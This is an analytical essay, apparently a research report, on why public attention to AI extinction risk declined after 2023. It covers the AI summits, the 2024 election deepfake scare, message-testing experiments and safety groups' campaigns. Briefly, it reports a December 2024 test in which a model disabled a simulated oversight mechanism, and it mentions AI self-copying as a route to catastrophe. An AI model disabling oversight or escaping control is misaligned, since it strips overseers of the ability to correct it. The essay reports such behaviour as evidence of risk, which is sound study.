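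Some academics and campaigners also thought extinction had received too much attention. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended the Bletchley summit, called the focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said it had drowned out other concerns and given policymakers little they could act on now.

Mitchell's second point was weaker after Seoul than in 2023, because by then ministers had described specific dangerous abilities and companies had promised to set limits for them, which gave policymakers something to act on. Her first point is harder to settle. Participants at Bletchley said that governments could address both present and future harms, and the declaration covers both, but time at a two-day summit is limited.

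Bouverot's own objection was partly about tone. She said the word "safety" tends to make people focus on the risks and keeps them off "the front foot". She asked what "red teaming" or "frontier models" meant to ordinary citizens, and wanted to talk about detecting cancer and improving education instead. This was sensible advice about communication but a weak argument about risk, because a danger can be real even if people don't like hearing about it.

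### The complaint and the reply

Tegmark blamed technology companies for the loss of attention, but other safety advocates blamed the hosts. Stuart Russell said that safety had been "downgraded" and that France seemed to want to "charge ahead" without placing obligations on companies. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, thought the summit looked a lot like a French industry fair.

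Critics also argued that the Seoul summit had diluted what made the first summit unique by adding innovation and inclusion, which governments already discussed at many other meetings. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found some merit in this argument.

Shortly before the Paris summit, Bouverot said about AI escaping human control that there was "no evidence of that risk today". There was little experimental evidence when France chose its agenda in 2024. But by the time she spoke, researchers had published the December 2024 test in which a model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. That test was evidence of the risk, though it did not prove that a disaster was likely.

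Defenders of the summits could reply that Seoul produced more than Bletchley did. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text, in which the companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They would decide in advance what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish all this before the Paris summit. They would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

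On paper, the commitments were a promise to stop under certain conditions, which the companies had not given the White House in 2023. They resembled what the signatories of the pause letter wanted, except that each company would choose its own limit and judge whether it had crossed it. Nobody could penalise a company that broke its word. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that governments would "obviously" have to add regulation.

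There was already reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's safety institute test their models before release, but three had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Not every signatory wanted to talk about severe risks, either. In the announcement, Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, praised governments and industry for having "increasingly focused on the most pressing concerns", among which he listed misinformation, data security and bias. He did not name loss of control, though he may have meant it by "keeping humans in the loop", which he also listed.

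The scientific report is better evidence that the work continued. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Bengio led a large group of researchers in writing it, on the model of the UN's climate assessments. They published an interim version just before Seoul and the full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, just before Paris. The report covers loss of control at length, and a second edition followed in 2026. South Korea, Japan and Canada also announced safety institutes around the time of the Seoul summit.

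So officials and scientists were still working on catastrophic risk after most politicians had stopped making speeches about it. Their work rebuts the charge that governments abandoned the problem, but not the charge that they stopped drawing attention to it, because hardly anyone outside the field reads reports on how to evaluate models.

### When the agenda changed

In November 2023, the British government still expected the next two meetings to be safety summits. The French commission delivered its report in March 2024, Britain and South Korea announced their wider agenda on 12 April, and leaders in Seoul referred to the "AI Action Summit" on 21 May. Two days later, CSIS reported that French officials planned to make safety only one of five topics.

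The change of subject came too late to explain most of the fall in public concern, which YouGov had recorded by 18 March, more than three weeks before the Seoul announcement. Attendance and news coverage were both lower at Seoul than at Bletchley, but this was to be expected of a small summit held partly online, and is weak evidence about whether journalists had lost interest in the danger.

Bouverot thought the summit reflected a change that had already happened. "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," she said, and she called the time of Bletchley "a bit of a science fiction moment". She had an obvious reason to deny responsibility, but the dates support her account.

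I doubt that changing public opinion was the main reason for the French agenda, though. Macron had been promoting open AI since at least 2018, and France was resisting strict rules for powerful models soon after the Bletchley summit. It had also volunteered to host a later summit when concern in the United States was only a few points below its peak. Much of the change happened because Britain, which had built its summit around safety, handed the series to France, which had never liked that emphasis. France would probably have planned much the same summit if Americans had stayed as worried as they were in April 2023.

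The handover still mattered to people seeking binding rules, because the more ambitious proposals from Bletchley needed a host willing to press for them. Bouverot said in July 2024 that she did not want further commitments, even voluntary ones. She preferred to take stock of the existing commitments and develop public standards that people could use to check companies. Standards might well have been more useful than another round of promises, but they take years to write and rarely make headlines.

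India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Americans' concern about extinction had largely recovered by then, but "safety" was still missing from the summit's title.

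## The view that deepfakes and election fears took over the news

While diplomats were planning the Seoul summit, thousands of voters in New Hampshire were getting phone calls that used a fake Joe Biden voice. The OECD's *Experts Warn AI-Driven Misinformation Could Threaten 2024-25 Elections* (2024) reported that more than 50 countries, with about 4 billion voters in total, were due to vote in 2024 or 2025, and that risk experts were warning that AI could spread misinformation on a large scale.

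On this view, existential risk lost attention because journalists and politicians found a more immediate AI danger to talk about. "AI risk" came to mean fake audio and video, which could happen without anyone changing their mind about the risk of extinction. In a stronger version of this view, the election fears also turned out to be exaggerated, which made other warnings about AI sound exaggerated too.

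In 2023 many people had made the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction was drawing attention and money away from harms AI was already causing. One of them was Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI.

### January and February 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's yearly ranking of global risks put misinformation and disinformation first among short-term risks, and the forum said AI was amplifying them. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Assess Origins of Public Concerns About AI*, describes the top risk as "AI-powered misinformation", but the forum's category included misinformation and disinformation of every kind.

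The Biden calls went out on 21 January, two days before the state's presidential primary. The FCC, the US telecoms regulator, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over the calls. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote a script that included Biden's catchphrase "malarkey", and an acquaintance turned it into audio with commercial voice software for $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls that urged likely Democratic voters to "save your vote for the November election". The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to get people to vote for Biden.

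According to Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer testified that he wanted to give people a wake-up call about AI, and called the stunt "my one good deed this year". A defendant has every reason to say this, and the jury cleared him in June 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. But he had also told investigators in February 2024 that he chose that phone number partly because its owner had media contacts, so he probably did want publicity. If he was sincere, the year's best-known election deepfake was meant as a warning about AI.

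Later that January, people spread sexually explicit AI images of Taylor Swift on the social network X, which blocked searches for her name for a few days. In August, Donald Trump posted pictures that falsely suggested Swift and her fans supported him. Some were AI fakes, and two were real photographs of a woman who liked both Swift and Trump. The explicit images were more typical of deepfakes. The Munich Security Conference cites an estimate that sexual images of women made without their consent account for about 90% of all deepfakes.

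Officials and companies reacted quickly. On 8 February the FCC confirmed that existing limits on robocalls cover AI voices. The next week, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord to help detect and label deceptive AI content about the year's elections. Many US states also passed laws on election deepfakes. The American Prospect (2026) reports that most of these laws only require political campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps's warning that legislators would be "addressing yesterday's problems."

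Deepfakes were an easier subject for politicians than extinction. Anyone could listen to the fake Biden recording, labelling deepfakes costs companies little, and politicians could easily imagine being the next victims. Some safety organisations also campaigned against deepfakes.

### What the counts of news stories show

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) tracked about 1,500 English-language news sources week by week. The share of stories that mentioned both AI and elections grew after 2022. So did the share that also contained the word "threat", though it had declined by May 2025.

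This supports the first half of the view, that election fears took up more of the news. But Simon and Altay did not count stories about extinction, so their charts can't show whether one subject replaced the other. Coverage of AI was also growing, so editors could have run more stories about deepfakes without dropping any about extinction.

Counts of harmful incidents suggest an earlier shift toward deepfakes. Deepfakes have made up almost a third of the AI incidents reported each year since the start of 2023, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025). Before 2023, the systems most often involved included self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation. TIME found that incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered incidents involving those three systems combined.

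Deepfakes became the leading kind of AI incident in the same year that extinction made headlines. The two fears rose together, as one would expect if both came from the same sudden improvement in generative AI. Incident databases are also poor evidence of whether deepfakes displaced extinction in the news, because they mostly record harms that have already happened and so can't include extinction.

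Harms of any kind may have been taking up a smaller share of AI news. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks media reports, has recorded growing coverage of AI incidents, but that coverage makes up a falling share of all AI news. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found in *Disappointment or hype* that three leading American newspapers emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures. Their readers would have read less about extinction, but stories about product launches and office software could have displaced it as easily as stories about fake videos.

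### What happened in the elections

AI fakes made up a small part of the false information that fact-checkers found in 2024. Simon and Altay collected several counts:

| Who counted | What they examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Fact-checked misinformation on its platforms during elections worldwide | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
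| Rahman and colleagues | Content that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| News Literacy Project, a US nonprofit | Misinformation about the US election | About 6% |

Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers can miss messages in private groups or fakes good enough to fool them, but all four separate counts were low.

The political scientists' explanation is that votes are hard to change. Most people have settled loyalties before an election, and even expensive advertising sways very few of them. Someone who wants to mislead voters also has to reach them, and AI makes a false video cheaper to produce, but that doesn't get it an audience.

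In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by WIRED magazine. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government.

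For the other 39 cases, they estimated that the same deception would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars without AI. Kramer could have hired an impersonator. Other people made "cheap fakes" with ordinary editing, such as slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or cutting the word "not" from an Indian politician's speech. One supposed deepfake in the database actually featured a hired actor.

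Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation, so they were assessing their own forecast. They also acknowledged that the database might be missing many cases. A German Marshall Fund list had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023, and even 133 is a small number for so many elections.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, likewise found no evidence that AI fakes had changed an election result. In the United States, a security researcher told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the invented story about immigrants eating pets or the false claims about hurricane relief. PolitiFact observed that the fake Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

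The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body that studies threats to reliable information, reached a gloomier conclusion. It found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the countries that held elections in 2024, and classed 69% of the incidents as harmful. These figures conflict less with the other findings than they appear to, because a country counts towards the 80% if it had any incident at all, and calling an incident harmful is a judgment about its role that doesn't measure how many votes it changed. A fake can also do damage without changing a result, by humiliating a candidate or making opponents hate each other more.

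### Whether the election scare discredited other warnings

Many experts had expected AI to play a bigger role in the elections than it did. Simon and Altay quote one working group in which every participant admitted this. Similar fears had been mistaken before. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use it to generate misinformation. News outlets worried about a flood of fakes when Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, but Kapoor and Narayanan found no evidence of large-scale persuasion with either model.

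Someone who remembered all this could reasonably become more sceptical of the next warning about AI, especially since the same people sometimes warned about both deepfakes and the wider risks of AI. Hinton had talked about fakes and elections in the week he left Google, and the pause letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda.

There is little sign that the public drew this lesson, though. In March 2025, four months after the US election, YouGov asked Americans about 15 possible harms from AI. Misleading deepfakes ranked as the top concern, and 52% were very concerned about AI spreading political propaganda. Many respondents may have been thinking of fraud or pornography when they answered about deepfakes, but that is less likely to explain their answers about propaganda. If the quiet elections did not discredit warnings about deepfakes, they are unlikely to have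 discredited warnings about extinction by association.

The timing is also wrong, because most of the verdicts on the election scare came out in late 2024 or afterwards, when attention to existential risk had been fading for a year. They could have helped keep attention low among journalists and officials, who were more likely to read them.

The failed prediction about deepfakes is weak evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Deepfakes had little effect because voters are stubborn, liars already had cheap tools and audiences are hard to reach. None of that would stop an AI system from copying itself to another computer. A sceptic could still conclude from the elections that people who know what a technology can produce may be bad at predicting what society will do with it. That applies more to some routes to catastrophe, such as those where an AI system has to persuade many people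 to help it, than to others.

The warnings may also have contributed to the mild outcome by making people vigilant. Simon and Altay acknowledge this possibility, though they think the danger was exaggerated. No one can test it by rerunning the elections without the warnings.

### Experiments with extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' 2023 complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

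Each experiment had four main groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were based on real ones, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential harm, immediate harm and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The February experiment covered capability, the May experiment covered likelihood and impact, and the June experiment covered all three. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none.

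| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
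| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would pass by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to compensate.

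If extinction stories distracted people from AI's immediate harms, reading them should have lowered people's ratings of those harms. Only the rating for impact in May fell. That result narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not reappear in June, though the June experiment had no British participants. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. The headlines did raise people's sense that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is modest given that people were tested straight after reading.

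### Why this does not settle the reverse effect

Deepfake stories could explain the fading only if they reduced worry about extinction. The experiments neither imply nor rule out that effect. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. Worry about immediate harms may be hard to dislodge because it is already strong and rests on familiar examples, while worry about extinction, which is weaker and more speculative, might give way easily.

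Hoes and Gilardi collected the data needed to check this. One group read only about immediate harms, and in June all participants also rated existential risk. But Hoes and Gilardi don't report an estimate for that comparison in the main text of their article. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate it.

Even a clear answer would be about concern, but attention fell more than concern did. People answering a questionnaire can report several worries at once, while an editor with room for one AI story on the front page has to choose, as does a senator with time for one bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

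For institutions, it is hard to show that one subject pushed the other out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the original complaint into steps and examines whether talk of extinction really caused each supposed effect. For example, investment in AI rose along with that talk, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. The reverse claim, that deepfakes pushed extinction out of the news, has the same problem. Coverage of extinction could have faded because the subject was no longer new, and coverage of deepfakes could have risen because they kept happening.

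### Searches, followers and grants

In late 2023, someone working in AI governance tried to test the original complaint against real-world evidence and posted the results on an online forum for effective altruists. The writer admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

Google searches for subjects such as algorithmic bias had mostly risen since the spring surge in attention to existential risk. The writer also built a statistical model of searches since January 2022 that tried to account for growing interest in AI overall. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about as much. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

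Prominent critics of the extinction warnings, including the linguist Emily Bender, gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the surge as before it. Their organisations could still raise money. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021.

The writer acknowledged that the model almost certainly left out other causes of people's searches, and that copyright covers a lot that has nothing to do with AI. The writer also noted that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so a change in their priorities might not have shown up yet. Each piece of evidence was weak alone, and the writer came to think that arguing about distraction drew attention away from how large the risks are.

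Like the experiments, this analysis was about whether attention to extinction risk drew attention away from other harms, not the reverse. But it also found that searches for existential risk had already fallen back towards their usual level by late 2023, before the fake Biden call, the Swift images and the Munich accord. The deepfake scare of 2024 therefore can't have started the decline.

The scare over deepfakes and the election could have made the decline worse. It began shortly before YouGov's March 2024 poll found lower concern about extinction, but concern then hardly changed as the US election approached. If deepfake stories had been displacing fear of extinction, the effect should have been visible that autumn.

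### Worry about jobs

Another possibility is that concern about jobs replaced concern about extinction. In 2024 about three-quarters of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs, around twice the share who were concerned about extinction. Participants in the Zurich experiments also worried much more about present problems, including job losses, than about catastrophe, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

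The Centre for Future Generations, which wants the public to act on AI risk, argues in *From catastrophic to concrete* that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as losing work.

But in 2023, when extinction was in the headlines, Gallup had recorded about the same share of people expecting job losses, so it found no surge in that concern that could have drawn attention away from extinction.

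## The view that safety organisations stopped making the public case

The Future of Life Institute, which spent spring 2023 warning about extinction and organised the pause letter, helped launch a campaign to ban deepfakes in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, put much of its political effort in 2024 into a California bill. Perhaps journalists ran fewer stories about existential risk because the people who used to supply them had moved on to policy work, technical research or more familiar harms.

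Safety organisations wrote a good deal about their plans in 2024, so this explanation is easier to check than most. The two groups behind the 2023 statements did talk less about extinction, but others became blunter.

### After the pause letter and the extinction statement

On the pause letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre (2024), executive director of the Future of Life Institute, listed the dangers of AI in *The Pause Letter* as misinformation, impersonation, mass automation, terrorists with biological and chemical weapons, extreme concentration of power "and many more". He did not use the word "extinction", but he did warn about "uncontrollable systems", and he wanted lawmakers to impose safety on companies that had sped up when asked to pause. The change is smaller than it looks, because the pause letter had also put propaganda and lost jobs first, but its signatories had also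 asked about nonhuman minds that might replace us.

The deepfake campaign brought in allies with no particular interest in superintelligence, such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Women Against Violence Europe. More than 850 people had signed its open letter by 23 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). The signatories wanted criminal penalties for making harmful deepfakes and a legal duty on developers to stop their products from being used that way. The second demand connects the campaign to the institute's older concerns. Aguirre, citing deepfake pornography, complained that companies face almost no liability when people misuse their AI. A law that made developers liable for such pornography would set a precedent for making them liable for more serious harms.

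The institute also kept warning about existential risk. It announced the deepfake campaign in a newsletter, Future of Life Institute's *FLI x The Elders, and #BanDeepfakes*, that opened with a separate open letter written with The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. More than 2,500 people signed that letter, which urged governments to act on the existential risk from ungoverned AI, the climate crisis, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The deepfake campaign continued, though, and in August the singer Annie Lennox was publicly supporting it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Ara and Annie Lennox speak out on deepfakes* (2024).

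On the anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2024) celebrated a year of "unprecedented momentum and progress addressing risks from AI", and the European Parliament had just approved the AI Act. The institute's staff do not seem to have thought they were losing the public, and if they believed they were winning, they had little reason to repeat the previous year's warning.

The Center for AI Safety shifted towards federal and California policy and technical research. Its review of the year (Center for AI Safety, 2024) reported that it had set up a political arm, co-sponsored SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and helped win $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute. It also supplied computing power for 77 research papers, published a textbook, and built a 3,668-question test of models' knowledge about making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The review does not mention extinction, though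 it describes the center's mission as reducing "societal-scale risks", a phrase from the extinction statement.

The Center for AI Safety's work on California's SB 1047 was quieter than its 2023 extinction statement, which Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton signed but which asked nothing of the public. Some of the work on the bill was still public. By the center's count, more than 4,000 supporters phoned the governor's office about it in one month.

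### ControlAI's route from deepfakes to extinction

ControlAI, the British campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, kept campaigning publicly. It spent November and December 2023 fighting proposals to exempt the largest models from the EU's AI Act. It then campaigned against deepfakes until June 2024. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators backed its proposals, and it led a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". It also drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

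In October 2024 ControlAI's staff published *A Narrow Path*, a proposal for a 20-year pause, which Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) introduced as a comprehensive plan to deal with extinction risk. Weiss-Blatt later cited the proposal as a sign of growing demands. ControlAI had therefore worked on a familiar harm while public concern was falling fastest, and turned to extinction risk after most of the decline had happened.

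### MIRI's plan to be blunter

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had mostly done technical research on alignment. In January 2024 MIRI said it now thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time. It saw a "glimmer of hope" because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers more willing to discuss extinction. It therefore planned to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and to aim for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

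MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, set out the strategy on 29 May, under the heading "Shut it Down". MIRI rejected the usual advice to stay inside the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider respectable: "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." Duleba planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. She ruled out organising protests or building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because other groups were doing both. She also wanted to rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already running short.

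Carrying out the plan took much longer than writing it. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team started the year with two people and had hired three more by late April. They disagreed about what audiences would understand, made many false starts on the website's text and missed its planned 2024 launch. Yudkowsky appeared on PBS News Hour in August, but some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. MIRI's spending had not grown much either. MIRI (2024) expected to spend $5.6 million on all its work that year, near the bottom of its annual range of $5.4 million to $7.7 million over the previous five years.

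The best evidence for the claim that warnings stopped comes from MIRI. When the forum user Roko prompted a discussion of what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that changing direction was "a lot of why 2024 looked quieter, from the outside, than 2023". MIRI had made public communication its top priority, but the public heard less from it for most of a year.

### Protesters and pollsters

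PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced models, never softened its message. In its call to protest on 13 May 2024, it said that AI "might end up destroying humanity" and that average estimates of the probability ranged from 9% to 40%. Protests took place in thirteen countries, up from six the previous October, when the organisers had advertised them under the title *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*.

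Few people came on either occasion. One October attendee, commenting on that announcement, said that 30 to 40 people had turned up and that about 80% of them were people the attendee already knew. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported about 20 protesters in London in May. Even there, the complaints were mixed. One speaker accused AI companies of stealing other people's work, and a freelance writer said she had lost commissions to ChatGPT, though she came mainly because she feared what later models might do.

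In July 2023 the AI Policy Institute commissioned a poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the extinction statement. Its 2024 polls more often concerned dangers that were already political issues. In April it asked about foreign adversaries, misinformation and privacy, according to its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. In June, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, rather than a race for the most powerful AI, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* (2024).

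The AI Policy Institute also showed voters real politicians' remarks about AI without naming the speakers. Its *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI* reports that remarks about responsible regulation did best and Senator Ted Cruz's dismissal of concerns about AI did worst. These results are useful to a candidate who wants a politically safe message on AI, but they give the candidate no reason to mention extinction.

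### The case for plain speech and the case against

Since joining MIRI, Duleba had heard several people argue for caution on the grounds that campaigners have limited credibility and shouldn't waste it by sounding strange. A group that talks about deepfakes or biological weapons can also recruit people who would never sign a letter about superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute did with the actors' union. Each small law then makes the next one easier to pass.

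Her main reply was that the small laws would not be enough. She expected policymakers to weaken any serious bill through ordinary bargaining. She thought they would stop the development of frontier AI only if they understood that it would kill everyone, "including their children". She added that many people at more diplomatic organisations privately agreed with MIRI but gave the public a milder version of their views, and that audiences can tell when someone is managing them. MIRI accepted that some people might stop inviting it.

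Much of this dispute is about policy. People who want companies to test their models and report accidents can achieve that with allies who care only about fraud or terrorism, but people who want a worldwide halt can't, because fraud does not justify one. Duleba's argument is strong if MIRI is right about what survival requires, but it gives little guidance to anyone who thinks safety tests and liability would be enough.

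ControlAI has since spoken plainly to legislators about AI risk. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of those she met backed a statement that acknowledged a concern that AI poses an extinction risk and called for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told her group that no lawmaker would back a statement worded so strongly.

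She began by handing over the 2023 extinction statement and letting the parliamentarian read the list of signatories, which sometimes produced a remark like "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She thought that if she opened by asserting that AI might kill everyone, a listener would just ask how she, a policy adviser, knew that. After the statement, she explained how the systems work. The hardest part was often that politicians had used chatbots and found them unimpressive. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

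One in three is a good result for a message that was expected to fail. But these politicians had agreed to a meeting about AI, and supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. The blunt and diplomatic approaches also overlap in practice. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) describes the group's British supporters as recognising superintelligence as a national security threat, which is the language the pragmatists recommend.

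### What the message tests measured

The main evidence against talking about extinction comes from a test that compared it with other themes. In October 2025, researchers from the Seismic Foundation (a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety) and the Centre for Future Generations tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Jobs came first and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though it was fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

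The researchers had expected this. They argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They admit one counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. They reply that its viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of European cities, whereas nobody has a comparable memory of losing control of an AI.

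This kind of test forces people to rank messages, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. It also measures which messages people find compelling, not whether they later write to a legislator. Each theme had only three messages, so a single odd sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the average for mental health. The result is a good reason for a campaign with one advertisement to choose jobs over extinction, but weaker evidence that talking about extinction has no effect.

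Extinction messages have done better when tested on their own. In the Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction slightly raised people's sense that AI could cause a catastrophe. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports a survey that asked Americans and Dutch people the same questions before and after they saw articles or videos. When a reader found the tone of Yudkowsky's TIME article unprofessional, someone from the Existential Risk Observatory replied that the article's numbers in the group's tests were "actually pretty good". But everyone in the study saw the material, so it had no comparison group to show how much people were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

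*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

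The 89 people in the analysis had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke. Soares also co-wrote the study. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply shut out talk of extinction, but people may respond differently to one line in an advertisement than to an hour in a lecture hall.

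In an earlier survey by Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement. According to the group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, only 23.4% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Many argued that other threats were more imminent. This suggests that it is harder to persuade people to put the warning ahead of other concerns than to persuade them to believe it.

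### Whether the change of message came first

If softer messages caused attention to fall, they should have come before it fell.

| Date | Who | What they did | Danger they stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | ControlAI | Began its deepfake campaign | Sexual images, fraud, misinformation |
| January 2024 | MIRI | Put policy and communication ahead of research | Extinction |
| February 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Launched a deepfake campaign | Sexual images, fraud, misinformation |
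| February 2024 | Future of Life Institute and The Elders | Published an open letter | Existential risk from AI and three other threats |
| 22 March 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Marked the pause letter's anniversary | Misinformation, lost jobs, weapons, concentrated power |
| 13 May 2024 | PauseAI | Protested in thirteen countries | Extinction |
| 29 May 2024 | MIRI | Published "Shut it Down" | Extinction |
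| October 2024 | ControlAI | Published *A Narrow Path* | Extinction |

Searches for existential risk had fallen back towards their usual level by late 2023, and YouGov had recorded most of the fall in concern by 18 March 2024. Aguirre's statement came four days later, and the Future of Life Institute's deepfake campaign had by then been running for only about a month. ControlAI started early enough to have contributed to the decline, but it was a small group that most Americans had never heard of.

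A better test is whether journalists still wanted to interview MIRI's people. Howe's review says that in 2023 they wanted more interviews, especially with Yudkowsky, than MIRI could provide, but that demand "slackened somewhat" in 2024. If other groups had gone quiet while journalists still wanted warnings, demand for MIRI should have risen, because it was offering the bluntest warnings available. This is one organisation's impression, without figures, but it suggests that journalists lost interest before they ran out of people to quote.

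It is also consistent with a more modest version of the claim. Safety organisations may have missed an opportunity because they were unprepared, without having abandoned the public. MIRI turned down publicity in 2023 because it had too few spokespeople, and the website and book it began planning in 2024 would have been most useful a year earlier. Apart from the spring of 2023, most safety organisations had never campaigned for mass support anyway. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously.

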